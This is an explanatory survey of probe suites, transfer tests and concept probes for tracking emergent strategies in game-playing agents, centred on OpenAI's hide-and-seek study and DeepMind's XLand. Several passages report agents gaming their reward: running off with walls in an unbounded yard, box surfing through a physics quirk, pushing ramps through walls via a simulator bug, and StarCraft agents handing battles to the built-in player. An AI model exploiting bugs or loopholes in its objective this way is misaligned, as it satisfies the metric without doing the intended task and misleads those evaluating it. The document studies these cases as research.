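# Probe tasks and concept probes for tracking new behaviours across the training of game-playing agents

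## What a probe suite measures and why scores are not enough

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game or a simulated room. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that can be positive or negative. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Over millions of games, an agent that began with random moves can become stronger than any human player.

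Researchers usually track this training with a score, such as the average reward, the share of games won, or a rating like those used for chess players. A score measures how well an agent plays but gives very little information about how it plays. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes agents trained at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek. The agents went through six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy, and the last two surprised the researchers. To track such changes, researchers save copies of an agent during training and run the same fixed set of tests, called a probe suite, on each copy. The suite may include handmade tasks, counts from ordinary play, and simple classifiers that read the agent's internal state.

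### Agents, policies and checkpoints

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains the field's terms using board games. A position is a state, a move is an action, the result of the game is the reward, and a player's strategy is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every state. In most current agents, the policy is a neural network, a long calculation with many adjustable numbers called weights. The network takes the state as a list of numbers and outputs action probabilities. The intermediate results of the calculation are the network's activations.

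Many game-playing agents learn by self-play, against copies or variants of themselves. The opponents improve along with the learner, so it always has an opponent of about its own strength. The agent's co-players (the other players in its game, whether opponents or teammates) therefore change throughout training, and a new habit may be a response to something the other side has just started doing.

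A checkpoint is a saved copy of the network at one point in training. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained DeepMind's chess program for a million steps and saved it after every thousand, so the saved copies can be tested to find when a given piece of chess knowledge appeared. Such tests often use held-out tasks, which the agent never met in training. Success on a held-out task has to come from something more general than practice on that task. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, from DeepMind's XLand project, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) used Capture the Flag as a held-out game for an agent that had trained on 700,000 other games.

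### How a smooth score can hide a new strategy

In an invented game, a courier must carry a parcel across a yard, past a guard, to a gate. The reward is 1 if the courier arrives and 0 if the guard catches it. Early in training, the courier runs straight for the gate. Later, it waits behind a wall until the guard looks away, then walks. Suppose researchers test four checkpoints against three scripted guards: a slow one, an ordinary one, and a hasty one that soon leaves the gate to search.

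| Checkpoint | Strategy | Wins, slow guard | Wins, ordinary guard | Wins, hasty guard | Average reward | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always runs | 80% | 50% | 20% | 0.50 | 1000 |
| 2 | always runs | 85% | 55% | 25% | 0.55 | 1035 |
| 3 | always waits | 30% | 60% | 90% | 0.60 | 1070 |
| 4 | always waits | 35% | 65% | 95% | 0.65 | 1108 |

The reward climbs in a straight line. Between checkpoints 2 and 3 the courier gave up running altogether, and the line does not bend.

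The last column uses the Elo system, which chess federations use to rank players. If player *i* has rating $r_i$ and player *j* has rating $r_j$, the system predicts that *i* will win with probability

$$\hat p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}$$

After each game, the rating of *i* changes by $\eta\,(S - \hat p_{ij})$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss and $\eta$ is a constant, commonly 16 or 32. With $\eta = 16$, a win over an equal opponent is worth 8 points, however the player achieved it. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves that ratings stop changing when each player's predicted total of wins equals the actual total. In the example, every guard has a fixed rating of 1000, so only the courier's total number of wins matters, and it rises smoothly.

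If the numbers were slightly different, and checkpoint 3 won 25, 55 and 85 per cent of its games, its reward and rating would both be identical to those of checkpoint 2. The separate win rates would still hint at a change, because the slow guard would have gone from the easiest opponent to the hardest, but they would not show that the courier now waits.

Raw reward is even less informative when the opponent learns too. An agent that plays a symmetrical game against its own copy wins as often as it loses, at every stage of training. Unity's *ELO Rating System*, a manual page for developers who train agents in that game engine, recommends ratings over reward in competitive games largely because reward depends on how good the opponent is. However, ratings assume that a player who beats a stronger player will also beat a weaker one. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if three players always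 choose rock, paper and scissors respectively, all three get the same rating, although paper beats rock every time. Trained agents can show a similar pattern. In the Pokémon experiments of *VGC-Bench* (2025), one agent beat another 83 games to 17, the loser beat a third agent by the same margin, and that third agent beat the original winner 62 to 38. The cycle appeared when all agents used a single team of Pokémon and weakened as the number of teams grew.

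Scores can also stay flat while play changes in real training runs. In *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026), a movement controller learned by playing tag. Its Elo rating rose steeply for about 5,000 iterations, then stayed near 1200 while new strategies kept appearing. The paper has no formal measure of agility, so its claim that the strategies were new rests on description. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports that the behaviour of a language model trained to act as an agent varied a good deal while its reward stayed nearly flat. The reward began to rise only after the behaviour had steadied, though the paper does not claim that one caused the other.

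### Behaviour as a number, and what makes a change qualitative

"Behaviour" is a loose word in this literature, and some authors use it simply for the whole policy. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, a paper on explaining what agents do, give it a formal meaning: a pattern of actions across many episodes, an episode being one complete run of a game or task. They define a behaviour measure as any function

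$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

where $\Pi$ is the set of all possible policies and $\mathbb{R}$ the real numbers. The function takes a policy and returns one number, and a higher number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly.

The definition rests on four properties. A behaviour consists of actions, recurs across episodes, comes in degrees, and has a limited scope, so most of what the agent does is irrelevant to it. The paper's example of recurrence is a music service that answers one request in ten with *The Final Countdown*. Each choice of the song is unremarkable, and only the pattern needs explaining. The example of scope is tailgating, measured as the average probability that the driving agent does anything other than slow down, over a fixed set of situations in which another car is close ahead. Computing this doesn't require running the simulation, because it uses only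 the policy's action probabilities. For the courier, a measure of waiting could be the average probability of standing still over a fixed set of moments when the guard is looking. It would be 0 at checkpoint 2 and 1 at checkpoint 3.

Rachum and colleagues also tracked a simulated driving agent that was rewarded for driving fast, keeping to the right-hand lane and avoiding crashes. During the first four million steps it learned to slow down and keep right, and its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85. Then it learned to speed up and crashed more often. Its total reward still improved, because it gained more from the extra speed than it lost from the crashes, so someone tracking only total reward would have missed the rise in crashes.

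Behaviour changes by degrees, so researchers must decide how large a change counts as a new behaviour. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, use a criterion that works in a very small world, an 11 by 11 grid in which a mouse must reach a piece of cheese. The cheese is most often in the top-left corner. In a typical run, the agent first moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is. Later it heads for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way. Finally it goes straight to the cheese. The mouse and cheese can be arranged in 14,520 ways, few enough to write out the whole policy as a list of action probabilities. The researchers describe each strategy as a region in the space of such lists, and count the agent as following a strategy when its policy's distance from that region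 is less than 15 per cent of the greatest possible distance. They report that the exact cutoff matters little.

By this standard, a change is qualitative when a policy moves from close to one describable strategy to close to another, and quantitative when the agent gets better at the strategy it already has. In larger games nobody can list every state, so researchers settle for a measure that jumps from near zero to near its maximum, or for their own judgement of recorded games.

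Scores also do not always improve smoothly. Elliott and colleagues found that the mouse's scores had long plateaus broken by sudden improvements, which coincided with the changes in its strategy. Such a jump shows when the agent's behaviour changed, but not what the agent started to do.

### Four instruments

The tests in a probe suite observe quite different things, and the courier can serve to tell them apart.

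Probe tasks are tasks that researchers make by hand and keep out of training, to test whether an agent has a particular behaviour or ability. For the courier, they might build a yard with two walls and a guard who turns round every ten seconds. They put each checkpoint into the yard zero-shot, meaning without any further training there, and observe what the agent does. If the courier moves from wall to wall in time with the guard, it has the skill. Failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may lack the skill, or may have it but fail because the yard looks unfamiliar.

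In a transfer test, researchers train a checkpoint further on a new task, such as a yard with two guards, and train control agents on the same task, including, for example, one that starts from random weights. They then compare how fast each agent learns and how well it ends up playing. Baker and colleagues proposed this as a way to evaluate agents whose training has no fixed end point. The test measures a head start in learning, which is evidence that earlier training left something useful in the network. However, that may be an ability to recognise walls and guards that has nothing to do with waiting.

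A behavioural statistic is a quantity that researchers count during ordinary play, such as the number of seconds the courier stands still before setting off. Statistics need so little compute that researchers can calculate them at every checkpoint, and they require no staged situation. They can also change before the score does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, describes runs in which the number of turns an agent took per episode rose sharply about fifteen training steps before its reward collapsed. But researchers have to choose the right quantity, since a count of metres walked would barely change if the courier learned to wait. And unlike the measures of Rachum and colleagues, which hold the situations fixed, a count from live games also depends on the co-players. The courier may stand still longer only because the guards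 have become more watchful.

Concept probes look inside the network. A concept, as McGrath and colleagues define it, is a function that assigns a number to each position, for instance 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 if not. The probe is a small formula that tries to recover this number from the activations $z_1, \dots, z_n$ of one layer:

$$g(z) = w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + \dots + w_n z_n + b$$

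This is a weighted sum plus a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. To fit the probe, researchers run many positions through the network, record the activations, and label each position with the true value of the concept. They then choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that bring the output closest to the labels, and test the probe on positions they didn't use for fitting.

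Suppose the concept is "the guard is looking at the courier" and the layer has only three activations, which at some moment are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0. With weights of 0.8, −1.0 and 0.3 and a constant of −0.4, the sum is 1.0, and $\sigma(1.0)$ is about 0.73, which means the guard is probably looking at the courier. The arithmetic is the same for a layer of the AlphaZero network, which has 16,384 activations.

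Probing does not change the agent. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. An accurate probe shows that a weighted sum can extract information about the guard's gaze, but this is a correlation and does not prove that the courier acts on that information.

### Three degrees of foresight

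Each of these instruments starts with a person specifying a situation, task, quantity or concept, so what a suite can detect depends on what its designers had in mind when they finalised it.

The designers correctly anticipated some behaviours. For example, they expected the courier to learn to wait, built a yard that rewards waiting, and saw the result change at checkpoint 3.

Designers can expect other behaviours without foreseeing the form they will take. In an example from Rachum and colleagues, a designer builds a measure of overtaking around the moment when the car ahead is 20 metres away. An agent that changes lanes at that distance scores high, but one that tends to change lanes at 10 metres gets a misleadingly low score, even though it overtakes just as well.

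A suite can also miss unanticipated strategies, which nobody had thought of when it was fixed. For example, the courier might learn to push a crate against the guard's door and lock the guard in. A suite about running and waiting has no item that covers this. The measurements might still change, say if the seconds spent standing still drop to zero while the win rate goes up, but someone would have to look at the games to find out why.

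So two questions apply to every new behaviour, whether in hide-and-seek, chess or Diplomacy: how far did the test designers foresee it, and what revealed it? It may come to light through a test built to detect it, an unexplained change in a statistic, a person watching recordings, or a discovery method, which groups or summarises recorded behaviour or activations without a predefined list of behaviours. Even when designers expect a behaviour, they may learn that it has appeared only by watching a recording, because their test for it was too narrow.

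Published results make it look easier than it is to choose a measure in advance, because researchers often write the measure after they have seen the behaviour. Rachum and colleagues built their measure of crashing from six hand-picked moments in which the agent was about to crash. Elliott and colleagues based their list of strategies on what they found over many training runs. A curve that jumps exactly when the behaviour appears is good evidence that the measure works, but it doesn't show whether anyone would have had that measure ready before the first run.

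## OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents and their five transfer tests

The hide-and-seek study is a good first case because OpenAI's researchers wrote down which strategy they had expected to be the last, and then two more appeared. They also measured their agents in several ways and published the disappointing results along with the good ones.

### The game

Baker and colleagues put two teams of agents into a physics simulation, where one to three hiders try to stay out of sight of one to three seekers. Each episode has a new layout of walls and rooms, with loose boxes and two ramps. Agents can move around, drag nearby objects and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it. An episode lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 40 per cent, which gives the hiders 96 steps to run away or rearrange the boxes and ramps.

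Nobody earns anything during this preparation phase. Afterwards, each hider receives at every time step $t$

$$r_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if no seeker sees any hider} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and each seeker receives $-r_t$. If the hiders stay out of sight for 108 of the remaining 144 steps, each of them ends the episode with 108 − 36 = 72 points and each seeker with −72. There are no points for touching a box or a ramp. The only other rule is a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside the play area.

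The researchers added that penalty in response to an earlier strategy they hadn't expected. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about unexpected behaviour, reports that the first versions of the yard had no outer boundary. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, so they always won. This was the project's first unanticipated strategy, and it came before the six that made the project famous. The researchers treated it as a fault and fixed it by enclosing the yard and adding the penalty.

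### Six strategies

At first the seekers chase and the hiders run, both crudely. After about 25 million episodes the hiders begin to build forts: they push boxes together or against existing walls, lock them, and stay inside. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learn to drag a ramp up to the fort and go over the wall. About 10 million episodes later, the hiders respond by taking the ramps to the edge of the play area during the preparation phase and locking them there.

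These counts are rough. Ramp defence is listed at about 110 million episodes, but Baker and colleagues also report that their standard network took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach it. This difference of a fifth gives some idea of how precisely a phase can be dated. Whether a run reaches ramp defence at all depends on its scale. OpenAI reports in its post about the work that runs with small batches (the amount of experience used for each update to the network) never reached it in the episodes allotted to them.

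With the ramps locked at the far edge, the seekers seem to have no tools left. The researchers say in a footnote that they had believed this would be the last stage. They count no new strategy for about 270 million further episodes. Then, at around 380 million episodes, the seekers began to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort.

Box surfing depends on a quirk of the simulator. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and it can do so even when it isn't standing on the ground. If it stands on a box, grabs it and pushes itself forwards, the box moves too. In response, the hiders locked all unused boxes before building the fort. The paper's text gives no episode count for this sixth strategy.

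The designers foresaw some of the six strategies better than others. Anyone who puts boxes and ramps into a game would hope to see forts and ramp use, and the footnote shows that the designers had thought as far ahead as ramp defence. Everything surfing needs was in the game from the first episode, but the designers didn't know that their physics allowed it. OpenAI says it didn't know that some of the strategies were possible. The last defence is easy to predict after seeing surfing, but nobody predicted it before surfing appeared.

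### Why the authors did not rely on their curves

The hiders' reward rises and falls as both teams learn. In *AutoDIME* (Kanitscheider and Edwards, 2022), which used a slightly different version of the game, it fell when the seekers learned to chase, rose when the hiders learned to build forts, fell when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to defend against ramp use. The 72 points in the example above could therefore belong to novice builders whose opponents cannot use ramps, or to much more skilled hiders whose opponents can. A flat reward is also ambiguous, because both teams may be improving at the same pace or neither may be improving.

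Reward can also rise for a bad reason. Dharna and colleagues include Jakob Foerster's account of training agents to fight small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The reward went up, and the team thought training was going well until they watched the agents play. The agents had left the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's fairly competent built-in computer player then took over and won the battles.

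Elo ratings show whether an agent has improved on its predecessors, but Baker and colleagues object that the ratings don't show whether the improvement came from a new adaptation or from refining an old skill. In hide-and-seek, a seeker's rating could rise because it learned to surf or because it learned to run more efficiently.

OpenAI's third instrument was a set of behavioural statistics. The team tracked how far boxes and ramps moved, both over the whole game and during the preparation phase, and how many of them the agents locked. Several phases stand out in these curves. For example, when the hiders learn to build forts, they move and lock many more boxes during preparation.

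Still, the authors consider such statistics ambiguous. For example, they note that a measure of absolute movement does not record direction. A ramp moved five metres towards the fort gives the same reading as one moved five metres away, although the first is an attack and the second a defence. Splitting the count by phase of the game helps, because the seekers cannot move anything during preparation. The authors also expect that designing enough good statistics will become difficult and expensive as environments grow.

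Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders found they could push a ramp through the wall and out of the game by moving it into the corner of the yard at just the right angle. On a graph of ramp movement during preparation, exploiting this simulator bug would look much like ordinary ramp defence within the rules. A researcher would have to watch an episode to tell which the hiders were doing.

### The five tests

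Baker and colleagues built five transfer tests, which are small tasks with the same observations, actions and object types as hide-and-seek. OpenAI says the tests target capabilities its researchers thought agents might eventually acquire.

Three tasks concern memory and reasoning:

- **Object Counting.** The agent cannot leave its place. It watches six boxes, each of which slides to the left or to the right until a wall hides it. For many time steps after the last box has vanished, the agent has to report how many went each way. The authors intended this as a test of object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist out of sight.
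- **Lock and Return.** In a yard with six rooms, the agent must find a single box, lock it, and go back to where it started. It has to remember its starting point while it is busy with something else.
- **Sequential Lock.** Four boxes stand in three rooms that have no doors, only a ramp each. The boxes lock only in one particular order, which the agent cannot see. It must discover the order by trial, remember which boxes it has already dealt with, and use the ramps to get from room to room.

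The other two tests involve handling objects. In **Construction From Blueprint**, the agent has eight cubic boxes and must put one on each of up to four marked sites. In **Shelter Construction**, it has three long boxes and five cubic ones, and must build a shelter around a cylinder that cannot move.

Before training an agent on one of these tasks, the researchers reset the final layers of its policy network and value network to random weights. The value network, which is used only in training, predicts how much reward is still to come. The policy's final layer converts the network's internal features into actions, so the agent starts the new task with whatever it has learned to notice and remember, but without a learned way to act on it.

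For Object Counting, unlike the other tests, the researchers froze the policy and trained only a new classifier on its memory state. That state is held in an LSTM, a network component that carries information from one time step to the next. Strictly speaking, this test is a concept probe, because the agent itself learns nothing during it.

The researchers compared the hide-and-seek agents with two baselines. The first started from random weights. The second had trained in the same kind of environment using count-based exploration, in which an agent counts the states it has visited and earns reward for reaching rare ones. The second baseline is more informative because it has also spent a long time bumping into walls and pushing boxes, so if the hide-and-seek agent beats it, the advantage comes from something more than familiarity with the environment. The researchers ran every comparison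 with three seeds, meaning three separate runs with different random numbers.

On three of the five tasks (Lock and Return, Sequential Lock and Construction From Blueprint), the hide-and-seek agents learned faster and ended with a higher reward than either baseline, though only slightly. On Object Counting they did a little worse than the explorers. On Shelter Construction they reached the same final reward as the agents trained from scratch, but took slightly longer.

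That last result is odd, because these networks had played hundreds of millions of episodes of a game in which hiders mainly build shelters, yet they had no advantage in building one. The wins also need some caution. With three runs per condition and small margins, one lucky run can noticeably shift an average, so the results support little more than a modest head start.

### The same tests at each phase

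The experiment in Appendix A.5 of the paper is more interesting for tracking an agent through training. It tested a policy from each of the six phases on the whole suite. If the tests measured the abilities behind the strategies, the scores should change when the strategies do.

Of the five tests, Lock and Return came closest to being a useful probe. Performance rose by 20% from phase 1 to phase 6, which the authors take as a sign that the agents' memory improves during training. But this is a trend over the whole of training, and it doesn't identify any of the strategies.

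Object Counting peaked in phase 1, when the agents were running and chasing but had not yet used tools. This is possibly because keeping track of things that have gone out of sight matters more in a chase than inside a locked fort, but the experiment does not test this. So an ability can fade while the agents get better at the game, and testing only the final network would not reveal that the ability had once been stronger.

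The two manipulation tests provide the strongest evidence against tracking behaviour this way. Neither test distinguished phase 1 policies, which have never built anything, from phase 2 policies, which use tools and regularly build forts. Someone with only these two scores could not have said whether fort building began after 25 million episodes, after 300 million, or never, whereas a simple count of boxes locked during preparation easily shows when it began.

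### How a test can miss a skill the agent has

OpenAI says that watching the agents shows they can move objects precisely enough to build a shelter, but that they cannot use this skill in other contexts after only a little training. So the test failed to reveal a skill the agents plainly had, and the way transfer tests work makes it fairly clear how this can happen.

A fort-building hider has learned a long series of responses to particular circumstances. For example, when there are seekers in the yard, the preparation phase is running and the other hider is at the left-hand door, it fetches the box on the right. Shelter Construction has no seekers and nobody to hide, only a cylinder, so the circumstances that used to trigger building are missing. The agent also starts with a fresh final layer, so at first it acts more or less at random and has to rediscover building through trial and error,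 just as the control agent does. The features it learned in hide-and-seek may help, but they can also interfere because they are tuned to a different game, which would fit the slightly slower learning.

The scoring also makes transfer harder to detect. If a network with random weights can master the task in reasonable time, as it did here, its learning curve ends at the same height as the pretrained network's, and any benefit from pretraining can show only early in training.

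Baker and colleagues conjecture that the results were mixed because the agents' representations of skills are entangled. The parts of the network responsible for placing a box precisely, for example, would also contain much else about hide-and-seek, so further training could not easily isolate the useful part. The agents may have reused features, such as a good sense of where things are, on the tasks where they did well. To do better on the others, they would have had to reuse whole skills, which is much harder. Baker and colleagues expect clearer results from future agents that have to use each skill in many different contexts.

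The entanglement conjecture is plausible, but it came after the results, and the study did not test it directly or look for entanglement inside the networks. Construction From Blueprint also fits it a little awkwardly, because putting boxes on marked sites looks like a skill, and the hide-and-seek agents did better there than both baselines. Good features for locating boxes and sites may be enough for that task, but then it is hard to say in advance which tasks need features and which need skills.

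A zero-shot probe task would avoid some of these problems because it does not change the policy. To look for surfing, one could place a checkpoint's seekers in a yard with a locked ramp, a loose box and a finished fort, and count how often a seeker reaches the fort on top of the box. The yard would be easy to build, but designing it requires already knowing about surfing.

### What each instrument registered

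The table compares the three instruments on each of the six strategies. The reward column shows only the direction of change in the hiders' reward. In the last column, "no test" means none of the five tasks requires the strategy.

| Strategy | Episodes before it appeared | Hiders' reward | Object statistics | Transfer tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | from the start | falls | no clear mark | Object Counting at its peak |
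| Forts | about 25 million | rises | clear: hiders move and lock more boxes in preparation | manipulation tests show no gain |
| Ramp use | about 100 million | falls | clear: ramps move more | only indirectly, since Sequential Lock mixes ramps with memory |
| Ramp defence | about 110 million | rises | clear: hiders move and lock ramps in preparation | no test |
| Box surfing | about 380 million | falls | faint: boxes move slightly more in the main part of the game | no test |
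| Surf defence | later, no count in the text | rises | clear: hiders lock more boxes | no test; Lock and Return now 20% above phase 1 |

Reward changed with each new strategy but did not identify which one had emerged. Surfing and ramp use, for example, both appear only as an increase in the seekers' reward. The transfer tests did not identify any of the strategies either.

The object statistics did much better, except on surfing, the behaviour that mattered most. Box movement in the main part of the game rose slightly when the seekers began to surf, because a surfed box travels across the yard. But it would also have risen if the seekers had started shoving boxes out of their way, so a researcher who saw only that small rise would have had no reason to imagine an agent standing on a moving box. The average height of a seeker while it holds a box could be computed from the simulator's position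 data and would probably have shown surfing at once, but nobody would think to record it.

Surf defence is an encouraging case because a simple count of locked boxes registers it clearly, even though it was as unexpected as surfing. How much this proves depends on when the researchers chose their statistics, which they do not report. If they chose them after watching the agents, the curves only illustrate what they already knew. But the statistics are so basic that they could realistically have chosen them before the first long run, since moving and locking are the only things an agent can do to an object. In that case, a general-purpose count detected a strategy that nobody had foreseen.

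A magazine article, *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* (2019), says the team designed the transfer tests during its "post-game analysis" of hide-and-seek. The phrase is the journalist's, so it is weak evidence. If it is accurate, the designers already knew about surfing when they wrote the tests, so they did not leave it out for lack of foresight. The omission would make sense, because they wanted to test general abilities such as memory and construction rather than particular tricks.

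### Hiders that trap the seekers

OpenAI also tried other rules, including several variants with food, which a hider can eat for extra reward as long as no seeker sees it. In the variant called food protection, the hiders learned to trap the seekers.

The hiders now use dragging and locking to shut their opponents in, whereas in the main game they use them to shut themselves in. The object statistics would have difficulty telling the two behaviours apart, because the number of locked objects and the distance they have moved can be the same for a shelter and a cage. A statistic that shows who is inside is easy to define, such as the share of episodes in which a seeker cannot reach the open yard, but a small change in the reward was enough to make the existing list of measurements incomplete.

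### Later runs of the game

Several groups have since trained agents on hide-and-seek, and most of them knew from the start which behaviours to look for. Kanitscheider and Edwards, the clearest example, asked whether a "teacher" agent that chooses where the boxes and the ramp start could help the players learn. Reward was useless for measuring progress, so they used two statistics that they knew were connected with established phases. Total ramp movement indicated ramp use, and ramp movement during the preparation period indicated ramp defence.

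The researchers trained at least eight seeds in each condition, in a yard 9 metres wide instead of 6, where agents are less likely to find a new strategy by chance. Without a useful teacher, 60% of the runs reached ramp use and 25% reached ramp defence, while all the runs with the best teacher reached both. Three-quarters of the runs without a useful teacher therefore never showed ramp defence, even though the game allows it. If a probe for some behaviour stays at zero throughout a single run, the agent may only have been unlucky.

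The paper also reports anecdotally that when a new skill appears, the value network's estimates of future reward shift quickly in most situations, while the agents' actions change much only at a few decisive moments, such as when an agent picks up a ramp. If this holds generally, researchers could use sudden shifts in these estimates to detect that something has changed without a list of behaviours to look for, although they would still have to find out what changed.

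Two other replications list only the first four strategies, ending with locked ramps, and neither includes surfing. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, built a system for large-scale training and report that it reproduces OpenAI's solution up to five times faster. *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) uses a simpler yard with a single room, one box and one ramp. There, the hiders' average reward falls to about 25 when the seekers use the ramp to climb in, but it stays above zero, so the hiders still win on points. The evidence for the last two strategies therefore comes mainly from the original three seeds.

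Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, gave the agents the ability to fly and left out the ramps, which flying agents don't need. They report fort building after 2.3 million steps, against 25 million in the original, but the original figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, so the two aren't comparable. They also rewarded the hiders directly for closing doors and windows, and raised the difficulty level by level. With the traditional set-up, the hiders only ran away. They showed that agents can be taught to build forts, but the original result was interesting because nobody had taught its agents to do so.

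The most recent return to the game, *AgentGarten* (2026), uses pretrained AI models that play one against one, see the yard only through generated video images, and act by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, both sides review the games and add notes to a written playbook for the next round. The hiders built a shelter by round 4, and the seekers crossed a wall with a ramp by round 10. *AgentGarten* rightly warns against comparing these numbers with the earlier 25 and 100 million episodes to measure efficiency, since the models had already learned in pretraining what ramps are for. Their training data may even have included accounts of the 2019 experiment, which had been on the web for years. The milestones, forts and then ramps, again come from the original list.

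Reuse of the five transfer tests is much harder to find. *AgentGarten* reports the round in which each strategy appeared and the recorded games, but no transfer tests. OpenAI released the tasks so that others could measure learning progress with them, but in the clearest case of reuse, agents train on the task itself instead of being tested on what they learned elsewhere. *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems* (2021) turned Lock and Return into a game for several agents, who must lock all the boxes and return to their starting points. With two agents and two boxes, the paper's training method reached about 97%, while the methods it was compared with reached around 5% or less. DeepMind's XLand project, which has its own hide-and-seek task, gave its agents hand-made tasks without further training.

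## XLand's hand-made tasks and tournaments between checkpoints

OpenAI's agents learned one game, in which each side's goal was obvious. In XLand, Stooke and colleagues trained agents on a huge variety of program-generated games, so no list of expected strategies could cover them all. They tested the agents on thousands of other generated tasks and 42 hand-made ones, and had checkpoints of one agent play each other.

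### Worlds, games and co-players

An XLand task consists of a world, a game and co-players. The world is the physical scene at the start of the episode, a walled landscape of floors at several heights with ramps, players and loose objects. The objects are cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow. Each player can pick up and carry objects, and has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or a player for three seconds and then returns it to its starting place.

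The game gives each of the two or three players a goal. Goals use four relations: being near something (within a metre), being on a floor of some colour, seeing, and holding. Applied to the objects, players and floors, these yield 212 basic statements, such as "the opponent is near the purple sphere". A goal has one or more options, and each option is a set of statements, or their negations, that must all be true at once. If $\phi_{ij}(s)$ is 1 when statement $j$ of option $i$ is true in state $s$, and 0 when it is false, the reward is

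$$r(s) = \max_i \, \min_j \, \phi_{ij}(s)$$

A goal is satisfied when everything in at least one of its options is true. For example, "hold the black cube while standing on the grey floor, or see the opponent while the yellow cube is near the purple pyramid" is a goal with two options. The player earns one point for each step at which its goal is satisfied. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes, so the maximum score is 900.

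Hide-and-seek needs one statement per player. The seeker's goal is "I see the opponent", and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". At the other extreme, goals with three options of three statements each allow more than $10^{37}$ different two-player games.

The agent receives a camera image and its own goal, but not the reward, so it has to work out from the image whether it has succeeded. It also does not know the other players' goals and can only infer them from what they do.

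Later work has kept the basic scheme. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a grid-world version of XLand with similar relations, and *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* uses a richer successor, XLand 2.0.

### Generated tests and hand-made tests

The main test set contains 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. The agent plays each pair with seven different co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. One co-player never moves, another acts at random, and the rest are agents from earlier in the project. The sampling program spread the games evenly from fully cooperative to fully competitive, and from simple goals to complicated ones. The researchers kept all the test worlds and games out of training.

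This gives good coverage, but Stooke and colleagues note that it can be hard to know what challenge a generated task poses. An agent that improves at the two-option goal above may have become better at finding cubes, keeping an opponent in view, or choosing between options.

The 42 hand-made tasks are meant to make results easier to interpret. In one, the agent starts with a yellow cube in view on its left and a black cube on its right, and must take the path to the black cube even though both disappear from sight on the way. This tests object permanence, as OpenAI's Object Counting does, but the agent gets no further training for it. Other tasks are versions of known games, such as Capture the Flag and King of the Hill. Many put the agent in situations that the generator would produce very rarely or never, so they also test how well its abilities generalise. *How DeepMind's Generally Capable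 Agents Were Trained*, an explanation of the paper for non-specialists, warns that the goals in DeepMind's published videos are unusually easy to understand because people devised them, whereas the training goals were random.

The final agent averaged 585 points on the hand-made tasks and earned some reward on 36 of the 42. Earning some reward is an easy standard to meet, since a single rewarded step in any episode is enough.

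### Normalised score percentiles

Average reward is an especially poor measure here. During training, a filter discarded tasks the agent already did well on and tasks where it did no better than random actions. The training tasks therefore changed with the agent, so reward on them is weak evidence of progress. Rewards on a fixed test set are also hard to average because their scales differ between games. A good player might earn 800 points in one game and 20 in another.

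Stooke and colleagues divide the agent's score in each game by a reference score, which is what the best available mixture of trained agents achieves against the most difficult co-players. They then take the percentiles of these normalised scores from the 0th (the agent's worst game) to the 50th (its median game). One agent counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high at all 51 percentiles and higher at one or more.

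The rule can reverse a ranking by averages, as an invented example with two agents and five games shows.

| Game | Reference score | Agent X, points | Agent X, normalised | Agent Y, points | Agent Y, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 800 | 1.00 | 640 | 0.80 |
| B | 400 | 400 | 1.00 | 320 | 0.80 |
| C | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 160 | 0.80 |
| D | 50 | 0 | 0.00 | 5 | 0.10 |
| E | 20 | 0 | 0.00 | 4 | 0.20 |

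X has the higher average in both points (272 against about 226) and normalised score (0.56 against 0.54). But at the 0th, 25th and 50th percentiles, X's normalised scores are 0, 0 and 0.80, while Y's are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.80, so Y is the better agent by this measure. X's advantage in games A and B doesn't affect the comparison, because the measure ignores everything above the median. The researchers chose this measure because they wanted agents that rarely fail completely, even if those agents do less well in their best games.

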